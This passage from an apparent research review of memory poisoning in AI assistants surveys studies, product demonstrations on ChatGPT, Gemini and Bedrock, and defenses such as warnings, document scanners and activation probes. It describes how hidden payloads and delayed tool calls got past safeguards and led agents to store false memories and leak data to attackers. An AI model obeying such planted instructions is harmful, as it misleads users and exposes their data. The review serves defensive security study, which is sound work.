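When a model selected which notes to recall, the attack rarely succeeded on unrelated requests. The end-to-end success rate was at most 1.0 percent for preferences and 5.0 percent for agent actions. When the system copied every note into the context, these rates reached 5.0 and 11.0 percent. Selective recall therefore protects mainly unrelated work. It made little difference for related requests because the model recalled nearly every planted memory.

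For a similarity search, the researchers estimated the end-to-end rates instead of measuring them. Their highest estimate for unrelated agent tasks, 27.5 percent for Gemini, is probably too high. They assumed Gemini would use 41.7 percent of the recalled memories, a rate measured on the 12 cases where the selecting model had judged the memory useful. A similarity search would have recalled all 66 stored memories, most of them less relevant. When all 66 were in the context, Gemini used 10.6 percent of them.

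All these figures describe one later session, and the chance of at least one effect grows each time the user returns to the subject.

### How reliable the measurements are

Language models judged whether each planted memory had influenced the later session. When the researchers checked these judgments against human ratings, 97.5 percent of those for agent tasks were correct. Agent tasks are fairly easy to judge, since an execution log shows whether the agent tried to upload a file to the attacker's address.

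Conversations are harder to judge. The researchers report a weighted kappa of 0.73, which they describe as substantial agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance alone and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The version they used counts larger disagreements more heavily, so confusing a rating of 1 with a 4 counts nine times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2. But confusing a 1 with a 2 changes whether a memory counts as used, so the score is least sensitive to errors that affect the usage rate. The rates for strong influence depend on the line between 2 and 3 and have the same weakness, but a judge is less likely to find a strong effect where there was none.

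The judge also examined each session on its own, without comparing it to a matching session that lacked the planted memory. Some answers might have fitted the attacker's aim even without the memory. For example, an assistant may recommend a leading brand of kitchen mixer to someone it knows nothing about. The usage rates for brands and common political opinions may therefore include some coincidences, but an upload to an address that appears only in the memory can't be a coincidence.

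Like the recall tests, most of the usage tests relied on entries that the assistants had saved at the researchers' request, which gave a resistant model such as Claude as many test cases as the others. The end-to-end test checked this choice by using memories from the actual attack. With all notes in the context, every model used related memories at rates within five percentage points of the main results, except in Claude's agent actions. For those, there were only three such memories, too few to confirm or contradict the 60 percent in the main test.

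Two other choices may have raised the rates. Kimi had the planted memory as input when it wrote the related requests, so they probably fit the memory better than a typical request on the same subject would. The rewording that made memories easier to recall may also have made assistants more likely to act on them, because a reworded memory reads more like part of the task.

The software around the models was only partly realistic. The researchers used reconstructed system prompts and, to save money, cut Claude's from 5,348 lines to about a tenth of that length. In a comparison of 50 cases, the injection rate was 64 percent with the full prompt and 62 percent with the shortened one. This suggests that the cut did not affect how often Claude saved false memories, but it isn't evidence about how Claude uses memories later. The agent tasks ran in a simulation of OpenClaw, so a company's own agent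 might behave differently.

Each attack was limited to one poisoned document, which may have lowered the rates. Several memory entries supporting the same false preference might seem to confirm one another, but the tests don't show how much this would raise the usage rate.

### When email supplies the memory

An independent test of another attack also found high success rates at every step. *When Agents Remember Too Much* introduced GhostWriter, which reaches a personal agent through email and calendar invitations. In one scenario, the attacker sends a message claiming that a colleague's email address has changed, and the agent stores the new address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, it sends the email to the attacker.

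The agent processes new mail as it arrives, so the victim doesn't have to ask it to read anything. The attacker can be an outsider who relies on public information, or a colleague or contractor who knows the names of people and projects. Neither can open the memory store or the user's account. The attacker may want to mislead the agent, leak private information, secretly report on the user's activities, or make the agent exceed its permissions.

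The researchers ran 16 scenarios five times each on five memory systems and four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Each agent had already processed a simulated week of office mail and meetings. On average, the agents stored the false memory in about 98 percent of attempts. The memory changed their behavior in about 60 percent of the cases where they retrieved it.

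The 60 percent is again a usage rate. Even if the agents had retrieved every stored memory, the attack would have succeeded in only about 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 59 percent of attempts. Retrieval was usually high, averaging about 94 percent with the GPT and DeepSeek models, but in some combinations it fell to 57 percent with Gemini and 65 percent with Llama.

Most of the agents saved everything they received, so the attacker didn't have to persuade a model that the message was worth keeping. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform their input before saving it, sometimes lost the false claim. The 98 percent injection rate therefore doesn't mean that these models were easier to deceive than those Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

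ExpeL also had the lowest usage rates, between 28 and 63 percent depending on the model. It stores the steps of past tasks as examples, whereas the other systems mostly store facts. The researchers think agents treat an example as less binding than a fact. If so, the same content can have more or less influence depending on how a system presents it. MemoryOS with Llama used the memory 42 percent of the time, but this low rate is less reassuring because it was partly due to that agent struggling to complete any task.

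The wording of a message mattered most when the attacker wanted the agent to exceed its permissions, for example by sending mail without the user's review. Agents often followed firm instructions to do this but were less likely to follow polite or descriptive versions, which they could treat as optional. For misleading information, descriptive wording sometimes worked as well as firm instructions or better, since an attacker can state a false fact, such as a changed address, without telling the agent to do anything.

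The researchers also tried a standard prompt injection not designed for memory. The agents stored it about as often as the GhostWriter messages, but it affected later sessions in at most 16.7 percent of cases, largely because it seldom fit the later requests and so the agents rarely retrieved it.

GhostWriter covers a narrower range of cases than the main study. It used only sixteen scenarios, and repeating each one five times shows how much the models' responses vary without testing more kinds of attack. Its four models are also smaller or older than those in the main study. The usage rate of 60 percent is still close to the range that Pulipaka and colleagues found, although the two teams used different agents, memories and ways of delivering the attack.

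### When the attacker is another user

MINJA, an earlier attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), instead requires the attacker to talk to the agent directly, but not to edit its stored records. *MemForm* (2026) summarizes the method as planting memories through ordinary queries and feedback. The agent saves the exchanges as records of its own work and may draw on them when it later helps someone else.

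This threat is realistic for an agent that keeps one shared memory for many users. It is less realistic for a personal assistant because, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* points out, the attacker would need the user's login details to talk to it. An attacker who controls a document or sends an email doesn't need those details.

Direct access also gives a MINJA attacker more control over timing. They can send their queries just before the victim uses the agent, so the planted record doesn't have to survive for weeks or compete with many newer ones. The MINJA researchers argue that even if each user had a separate memory, an attacker could get around this by disguising their identity.

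MINJA reportedly planted its records in over 95 percent of attempts, and the full attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) questions how far these figures apply in practice, arguing that the original evaluation relied largely on "idealized or controlled settings". The study uses agents that work with health records and varies the attack's conditions to find what its success depends on.

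In tests by Yang and colleagues, planted memories had less effect when the memory store held more memories. If a hospital agent had thousands of genuine records, a planted one might be even less likely to be recalled, unless the attacker had worded it to match a particular request.

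## What has been seen in products and on the public web

Most of the success rates so far come from simulated assistants or research agents, so they don't show whether anyone plants memories in real products. Since 2024, researchers have published demonstrations on real products, each of which proves that an attack worked on the day of the test. In February 2026 Microsoft reported attempts by 31 companies, which shows that people outside laboratories want to plant memories, whether or not the attempts worked. Neither the demonstrations nor Microsoft's report documents a victim, meaning a person or organization whose assistant stored a planted memory and later acted on it.

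### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, attacked ChatGPT's memory feature soon after OpenAI launched it. His May 2024 post, *ChatGPT*, describes how he tried to plant false memories through a document on a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page. Each bullet point in the document became a separate memory, and ChatGPT used these memories in a new conversation. Planting memories through the image also worked.

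When Rehberger tried the attack through web pages, ChatGPT at first refused to call its memory tool, and he got past the refusal only a few times. He concluded that OpenAI was probably relying on a model to notice the attack, because a fixed rule against saving memories after browsing would have stopped every attempt.

He could plant dozens of false memories at once, and hidden text could also make ChatGPT delete all its saved memories. ChatGPT did show a "Memory updated" notice, which an attentive user could click to see what had changed.

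OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, arguing that an outsider who can add or delete entries in a user's profile has damaged the integrity of stored data, which is a security problem regardless of how the model came to make the changes. He also found it unclear why OpenAI had protected browsing but not images or connected documents.

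In June 2024 he reported a more serious version, later published as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It combined a planted memory with an older weakness in how ChatGPT's apps displayed images. The web address an app uses to fetch an image can contain other text, such as something the user has just typed. The planted memory was an instruction to load an image, which could be invisible, this way in every conversation, so the attacker's server received all the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies.

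OpenAI had added a check against such addresses in December 2023, but only in the web app. The macOS app that Rehberger attacked came out later without the check. OpenAI fixed that app in September 2024, and Rehberger then published the attack. The fix stopped the images from carrying data out, but Rehberger pointed out that a website or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

That memory took effect in every new chat, so it was never dormant. The false facts in his first demonstration were closer to sleeper memory poisoning because they mattered only in conversations related to them.

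### Gemini and the delayed write

Google's Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing outside content, a safeguard that ChatGPT lacked for documents. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger got around Gemini's safeguard by delaying the memory write until the user's next message.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini end the summary with a friendly question and treat an ordinary reply, such as "yes", as a request to save the attacker's facts. After the reply, Gemini stored that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. When Rehberger then asked Gemini for his age, it used the false entry.

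This delay comes before the memory is saved and lasts one turn of the conversation. It lets the attack bypass a safeguard, and is separate from the weeks that a planted memory may go unused. MPBench, the agent benchmark described earlier, also includes this kind of attack, in which a command waits for the user's reply.

Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low. The attack depends on a user opening a hostile document and then continuing the conversation, and Rehberger compared it to phishing. He replied that getting someone to continue a conversation is probably not difficult, and that the effect on one person can be significant even if few people are affected. Gemini also displayed a notice when it saved something, with a link to the list of saved information. Rehberger reported no fix in his post, but wrote that the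 product team might still decide on one.

Google had responded similarly to an earlier attack that used the same delay to steal data. According to Techzine, it restricted Gemini's ability to display links that could carry the data out, but did not address the underlying injection or the delayed tool call.

The Gemini demonstration also appears in a public database of AI incidents, as OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), dated 11 February. The entry describes a researcher's test and names no injured user, so counting database entries as victims would overstate the harm.

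Nassi, Cohen and Yair later attacked Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Their 14 scenarios fall into five classes of threat, one of which is permanent memory poisoning.

### An agent that leaked a booking days later

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the full sequence on an agent in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025). The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock, a platform companies use to build their own agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites. It used Amazon's Nova Premier model and the platform's default prompts, and it kept a separate memory for each user.

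At the end of a session, Bedrock has a model summarize the conversation and stores the summary. The summarized text includes whatever the agent's tools returned, such as a web page the user asked about. The researchers hid a payload in such a page to target the summarizing step. The assistant answered normally during the session, but the summary listed the attacker's instructions under an invented topic, next to the user's real goals.

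Several days later, the user came back to book another trip. Bedrock had added the stored summary to the agent's system instructions, so the agent included the attacker's steps in its plan along with the user's request. It booked the trip correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server, without showing this in the chat. Developers can configure Bedrock to keep such memories for up to 365 days.

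The team had left Bedrock Guardrails, the platform's optional filter, switched off. Amazon's representatives responded that the filter's policy against prompt attacks is effective and easy to enable. Palo Alto Networks agreed that the platform's built-in protections can mitigate this particular attack, and said that the fault lies in language models generally, not in Bedrock. The team did not report testing the attack with the protections on, or how often it worked with them off. The demonstration shows that the default memory design can carry an instruction from a page into a later session. It is weaker evidence about the agents that companies run, because some of them will have the filter enabled.

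### What the vendors fixed

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two of the restrictions that OpenAI had placed on ChatGPT's memory by 2025. If ChatGPT had used a connected app such as Gmail, it could not use memory in the same chat, and it could not open web addresses that an attacker had placed in memory.

Radware, a security company, found that the first restriction worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still consult its memory and then use a connected app. Radware used a shared file to plant two standing rules in ChatGPT's memory: to look up a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user wrote something, and to save any sensitive information the user shared. Because the harmful instructions were in the user's inbox, the attacker could presumably change them by sending another email. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led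 ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

Radware reported the attack in September 2025. Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced it within days, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. Radware reports a 100 percent success rate but does not give the number of attempts or say which part of the attack the fix blocked.

Another safeguard separates browsing from memory. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, ChatGPT passes web pages to a second model that has no access to the user's memories. That model was very easy to mislead, but it had no personal data to reveal. The separation is incomplete because ChatGPT sometimes builds its own reply from the second model's output, so text from a page might still reach the model that has the memory tool.

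Microsoft says it has added several layers of protection to its Copilot assistant, and that some memory attacks reported earlier no longer work. It does not say how many of those attacks it retested. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot as products on which researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning.

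These fixes have made it harder to steal data through memory, but planting a false preference doesn't require sending data out. The attacker only needs the assistant to save an entry like the one about Brand X.

### Checks on live websites

In 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether that memory write still worked on public products. They took attacks that had succeeded in their simulated setups and tried them by hand on the companies' websites.

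| Website and model | False memory stored |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 with extended thinking | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 25 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22 of 25 |

ChatGPT and Claude each stored one false memory, in both cases a preference or belief. Kimi stored 12 of 13 preferences and beliefs and 10 of 12 agent actions. So about two years after Rehberger's first report, a document could still be used to plant a false memory in ChatGPT.

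These figures are not success rates for the attack, because the researchers had left out every attempt that failed in the laboratory. Let s be the share of attacks that succeed in the laboratory, t the share of those that also succeed on the website, and u the share of laboratory failures that would succeed there. The success rate on the website is then

s × t + (1 − s) × u

The website checks estimate only how often attacks that succeeded in the laboratory also work on the website. In the laboratory, 6.5 percent of attacks on Claude's agent actions succeeded. Every one of those that the researchers tried on the website worked, so the share that carries over was close to 100 percent. If none of the attacks that failed in the laboratory would have worked on the website, the overall success rate there would be about 6.5 percent. If a tenth of them would have, it would be about 16 percent. Nobody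 has measured that share, but a reader who took 24 out of 25 as Claude's general rate would probably be far off.

The estimate of t is rough. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 80 to almost 100 percent, even if the 25 cases were chosen at random from the successful attacks.

The checks show that attacks that worked on the researchers' reconstruction also work on live products. If the live products had extra filters that the reconstruction lacked, those filters stopped very few of these attacks. The checks tested only whether the products saved the false memories, so they don't show how the products would have used them weeks later.

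### Memory instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

The best evidence of real-world attempts involves marketing. Many websites now have a button that opens an AI assistant with a prompt to summarize the page. Microsoft's security researchers found that some of these prompts also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future.

They examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. Such a link can contain a prewritten prompt in its address, so the text can be read. They identified 50 distinct prompts (the summary of their post says "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and food. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites. One came from a security company, and another promoted a site with an address similar to a better-known site's. The most aggressive were written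 to save whole passages of advertising copy in the assistant's memory.

All 31 were real businesses, and the researchers found no criminals among them. They traced the practice to free software that adds such buttons to a website. Its makers advertise the software as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A company can therefore try to plant memories by installing a plugin, without knowing how assistants work.

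A prefilled link reaches the memory by a different route from a payload hidden in a document. In the earlier notation, the user's input is U = (q, d), where q is a question and d is some outside content.

| | Prefilled link | Hidden payload |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's text enters | The user's message, q | The outside content, d |
| What the user does | Clicks a button or link | Asks the assistant to read something |
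| What the model has to get wrong | Nothing, since the text arrives as the user's request | It must mistake the document's text for the user's wish |
| What the user could notice | The prompt, in the link's address and in the chat | Often nothing |

The link thus avoids the harder part of the attack, because a prefilled prompt looks like a direct request from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences more readily from such requests than from documents. Labeling documents as untrusted doesn't protect against prefilled links, because the instruction isn't in a document. A prefilled link is a borderline case of sleeper memory poisoning, since it leaves the same kind of false entry but the user has, in a sense, sent the request.

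Microsoft did not measure any effect on users. Its post does not give the number of people who received or clicked the links or the number of memories saved, and it includes no observed case of a saved memory changing a later answer. Microsoft reports only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its most vivid example is a fictitious company whose finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned recommendation. The post also warns that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised", which is possible but goes beyond the data.

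It is also hard to estimate how common the practice is from the count of 50. The count leaves out links that never passed through the email the researchers examined, such as buttons that people find while browsing. If the researchers searched for suspicious prompts with the same keywords they recommend to other security teams, they would also have missed prompts that avoid words like "remember" and "trusted". That may partly explain why every prompt they found contained such a command. A survey of links also can't detect payloads hidden inside documents, so it can't be used to estimate how often those occur.

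### Whether anyone has been harmed

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, said that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly. He said that most known cases come from security researchers, which gives organizations time to prepare. He expects attackers to adopt planted memories later as a quiet way to keep their influence over a system.

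This is one specialist's judgment, and the article gives no figures for it. It is consistent with the existence of the summary buttons if "attackers" means criminals and spies, because the companies behind the buttons want customers and may not think of themselves as attacking anyone.

None of the accounts of the demonstrations or the summary buttons describes a confirmed victim, and neither does the article. That is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an attack with immediate effects, such as ransomware, which a company notices the same day. To trace a bad answer to a planted memory, someone has to notice that the answer was bad, find the memory entry, and connect it to a page the assistant read weeks earlier. The entry usually doesn't name that page.

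The records of clicks may also be gone by then. The search tool that Microsoft recommends for finding these links covers at most 30 days of raw data, whereas a Bedrock agent can keep a memory for a year. An organization that looked into a strange recommendation after two months could still find the memory without finding any record of the click.

A simple calculation shows how little an absence of reports may mean. Suppose that 1 victim in 100 works out what happened, and that 1 in 20 of those makes it public. (Both figures are invented.) Each victim then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a documented case. If victims come forward independently, the chance that N victims produce no public case at all is

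(1 − 1/2000)^N

On these assumptions, the chance of having no documented cases is about 61 percent with 1,000 victims and less than 1 percent with 10,000. The lack of documented cases would therefore be good evidence against harm on a very large scale, but almost no evidence against a thousand cases.

A planted memory may have no effect for months, so even a perfect count of victims today would omit people whose assistants have already stored one. A count of planted memories would include them, but only the companies that run the assistants could make one, and they would have to tell false memories from real ones.

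In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, from September 2026, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, conducted with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. Attacks that waited for a trigger or gradually changed the agent's behavior could pass security tests that checked each step individually, and only become apparent in later interactions.

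## Preventing and detecting the write

When an assistant is about to save the Brand X entry, the context still contains the evidence against it: the marketing page with the payload and the user's question about sugar. A check at this point can compare the proposed entry with what the user typed and find no preference for Brand X. A check a few weeks later couldn't make this comparison because only the entry would remain.

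Checking the write is also less work than checking every recall. An assistant writes a note once but may read it hundreds of times, and a check on recall that wrongly rejects a true note can withhold it repeatedly. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested both checks on ordinary conversations with no attack. A model that screened each message before the memory system processed it blocked 0.4 percent of the messages, while a model that screened notes on recall dropped 2.2 percent of them. The first model received the whole message and who had said it, but the second received only a short extracted sentence. The two checks also had different instructions, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

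When an assistant saves memories through a tool, the outside document is in its context as it decides what to save, and the software can still block the tool call. An external memory manager does not receive the document, so either a check has to run before the assistant answers, or the software has to mark the conversation for the manager as including outside text.

### Warnings and markings

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defenses that change only the text the model receives.

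1. Plain warning. A short block at the end of the system prompt instructs the model to treat instructions in documents as data, and not to update memory from outside content unless the user confirms the information.
2. Optimized warning. An automated search writes a longer warning by trying versions and revising them.
3. Marking. Labels show where the document begins and ends, and a reminder after it describes the text between them as untrusted.
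4. Warning plus marking. This combines the plain warning with the labels.

The optimized warning came from a search that tested each version on Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, with both poisoned documents and genuine requests to save something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the failures and proposed a revision. A length penalty kept the final warning to about 2,000 characters. Its main rule is that the model may call the memory tool only if the user's own typed message asks for a save.

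The researchers also tested an adaptive attack, developed against a known defense. Without a defense, the original attack planted between 64.2 and 99.8 percent of the false preferences and beliefs. The next table gives the percentages with each defense. Each cell lists the result for the original attack first and the adaptive attack second.

| Model, preferences and beliefs | Plain warning | Optimized warning | Marking | Warning plus marking |
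|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

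The rates for agent actions follow much the same pattern, mostly at a lower level.

| Model, agent actions | Plain warning | Optimized warning | Marking | Warning plus marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 / 56.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 70.0 / 59.5 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5 / 69.5 | 2.0 / 7.0 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
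| Kimi-K2.6 | 53.0 / 73.0 | 2.5 / 37.5 | 1.0 / 1.5 | 2.5 / 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 66.0 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 4.0 | 40.5 / 22.0 | 28.0 / 14.5 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals extend at most 4.3 points either way for preferences and 7.3 points for agent actions. For DeepSeek's preferences under the optimized warning and the adaptive attack, the paper gives 21.8 percent in its discussion but 25.2 percent in its tables.

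The same few lines of plain warning affected models very differently. Compared with no defense, the warning cut the share of false preferences that Gemini stored from 88.6 percent to zero, but GPT-5.4's share fell only from 99.4 percent to 96.8 percent. A developer who tested the warning only on Gemini would think it solved the problem.

The optimized warning did best against the original attack, with a rate of no more than 6.2 percent for any model. But the last stage of the search used that attack to find weaknesses in the warning, so these figures partly reflect tuning to it. With the adaptive attack, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2 to 64.6 percent. The researchers used one adaptive payload against all four defenses, and a payload tailored to each defense might succeed more often.

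Averaged over the six models, the adaptive attack planted 15 percent of the preferences under warning plus marking, 18 percent under the optimized warning, 27 percent under marking alone and 64 percent under the plain warning. No single defense was best for every model. The optimized warning worked best for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, and warning plus marking worked best for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. Combining the optimized warning with marking might work well for all four, but the researchers report no test of that combination.

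Marking was less dependable for Kimi than the table suggests. In a separate test on a sample of 100 documents, Kimi's rate for preferences under marking ranged from 3 to 61 percent depending on the payload's position in the document, while GPT-5.5's stayed between 3 and 8 percent. Language also mattered in one case. When the documents were in 20 languages other than English, the adaptive attack planted 49.5 percent of the memories in GPT-5.4 under warning plus marking, nearly twice its rate for preferences in English documents.

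The optimized warning instructs the model not to mention the injection and to go straight to the user's question. This keeps the false memory out of the store, but the user never learns that the page was hostile, a drawback that injection rates don't measure. All these results are for assistants with a memory tool. The researchers published no rates for an external manager with a defense in place.

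### Whether genuine requests still work

A warning that stopped all saving would score zero in both tables. To rule this out, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each of the six models 70 direct requests to remember something, once with the plain warning and once with the optimized one. The models called the memory tool in all but one of the 840 cases. The exception was Claude with the optimized warning.

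A judge model then compared each saved note with the request and found that 95.1 percent matched. The lowest rate was 87.1 percent, for Gemini with the plain warning, mostly because Gemini shortened the notes and dropped background the user had given. DeepSeek made a few stranger errors, such as replacing the word "user" with an invented name. The researchers report no comparable run without a warning, so the defenses may not have caused these errors.

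This test was easy because every request began by explicitly asking the assistant to remember something, and none came with a document. People also mention things in passing and expect the assistant to remember them. If a user planning dinner says that their daughter can't eat nuts, a model that strictly follows the optimized warning won't save that fact, because the user didn't ask it to. A harder case is a user who uploads a lease and asks the assistant to remember the date the rent is due. The user wants the date saved, but it comes from the document.

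### Scanning the document first

A document scanner is a separate model that reads the document before the assistant does. The version that Pulipaka and colleagues tested reports whether the text contains instructions aimed at an assistant and, if so, where they begin and end. The software can then cut them out and pass on the rest. Because the scan comes before the assistant answers, it would protect both a memory tool and an external manager.

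The researchers gave this job to five models with public weights, which received instructions but no special training. The 900 test documents each contained one payload at a random point. The payloads came from 20 templates, half aimed at memory and half general injections. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned documents that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags. The table gives ranges over three sets of documents, in percent.

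| Scanning model | True-positive rate | Payload correctly located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.9–100 | 95.5–98.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 97.9–99.8 | 92.1–96.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.8–97.0 | 63.8–74.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.8–88.0 | 47.8–60.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 67.5–85.5 | 34.2–47.0 |

The false-positive rate was 0.000 for every model. GPT-OSS-20B detected nearly all the payloads but often couldn't locate them. Without a location, a system has to withhold the whole document or take the risk. The standard for "correctly located" was also loose, since a rough match on the first and last words was enough.

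These figures are good, but they come from a fixed set of payloads. The researchers report no adaptive attack on the scanner, and Kimi's result under the optimized warning shows how much such an attack can change the results.

### How many alarms would be false

Poisoned documents are presumably rare, and rarity changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is poisoned. (This figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one.) Let p be that share, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are false is then

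(1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × t]

No alarm would be false if the false-positive rate f were exactly zero, as measured, but a test can't establish that. If a scanner flags none of n clean documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The paper doesn't give the number of clean documents. If the researchers scanned clean versions of all 900, the upper limit is 3/900, or about 0.33 percent.

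The next table applies this to a million documents, 100 of them poisoned, using Gemma-4-26B's 99.9 percent true-positive rate. That scanner would catch practically all 100.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.33% | 100 | 3,333 | 97% |

So the published results fit both a scanner that is never wrong and one whose alarms are false 97% of the time. To show that at least half the alarms would be real, the researchers would have needed to test about 30,000 clean documents without a false alarm. They told the scanner not to flag anything when unsure, which keeps false alarms down but might let a subtler payload through.

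Bhowmik measured a false-alarm rate above zero, though for a different check. The model that screened messages blocked 9 of 2,250 harmless ones, the 0.4 percent mentioned earlier. It blocked the same three messages in each of three runs, so the evidence amounts to 3 mistakes in 750 messages, and the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 1.2 percent. At 0.4 percent, and with the same assumed 1 in 10,000, about 98 percent of alarms would be false.

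Whether that matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only keeps one conversation out of memory, then 3,333 false alarms in a million documents mean a few lost notes, and catching 100 attacks may well justify that. If a security analyst has to investigate each alarm, 97 of every 100 investigations will be wasted, and analysts will soon start ignoring the alarms. Withholding whole documents can also make an assistant worse at ordinary tasks. Bhowmik cites an earlier result from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on such tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 percent.

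In Bhowmik's tests, screening every message used 1.5 percent more tokens (the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) and did not detectably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers. The margin of error on accuracy was between 2.4 and 4.6 points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a document, whereas a scanner reads the document's text. The probe learns from examples which patterns of activations go with a payload.

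Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six models with public weights. They used 125 clean documents and 250 poisoned examples, made by inserting payloads into the same documents at two positions. For each example, they averaged the activations over the user's query at each of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation).

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned example higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best type of single-layer probe had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99 across the six models, and combining several layers often gave more than 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers. Training on one payload position and testing on another changed AUROC by less than 0.005.

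GPT-OSS-20B stored no false memories in these experiments, yet its probe reached 0.98. The probe must therefore be detecting that a payload is present, whether or not it has fooled the model, so the software could warn the user even when the attack fails. However, the clean documents contained no inserted text, so the probe may react to any out-of-place sentence addressed to an assistant, including a harmless one.

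AUROC summarizes how well a probe ranks examples but doesn't give a false-positive rate, which depends on the score at which the alarm goes off. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of the same width. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99, set to catch 90 percent of poisoned documents, would also flag about 2.2 percent of clean ones. Because poisoned documents are so rare in the example with a million documents, the probe would raise about 22,000 false alarms and 90 real ones.

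The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. It failed when they simply reduced both models' activations to their main directions of variation: AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54, no better than guessing. It worked much better when they first rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, a method known as Procrustes alignment. The rotation is

R* = argmin ‖X_s R − X_t‖, with RᵀR = I

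Here X_s holds the activations of the model the probe was trained on, X_t holds those of the model being tested, and R is the matrix that turns one into the other. The condition RᵀR = I allows R to rotate or mirror the activations but not stretch them. "Argmin" means the R that minimizes the remaining difference. After this step, AUROC was mostly between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for the same simple type of probe trained directly on the model being tested.

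Different models therefore seem to represent a payload in partly similar ways. The alignment needs activations from both models, which limits its practical use. Only the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could build such probes for those models.

Attention is another internal signal, since successful attacks tended to draw more of a model's attention than failed ones. The researchers also compared successful and failed attacks at the level of single attention heads, the many small units that each control which parts of the input the model draws on. For each head, they measured the share of its attention to the document that went to the payload. In Qwen-3.6-35B, the most informative head was in the first layer, and the payload's share was 26 points higher when the attack worked. In Gemma-4-E2B, it was in layer 14, with a gap of 28 points.

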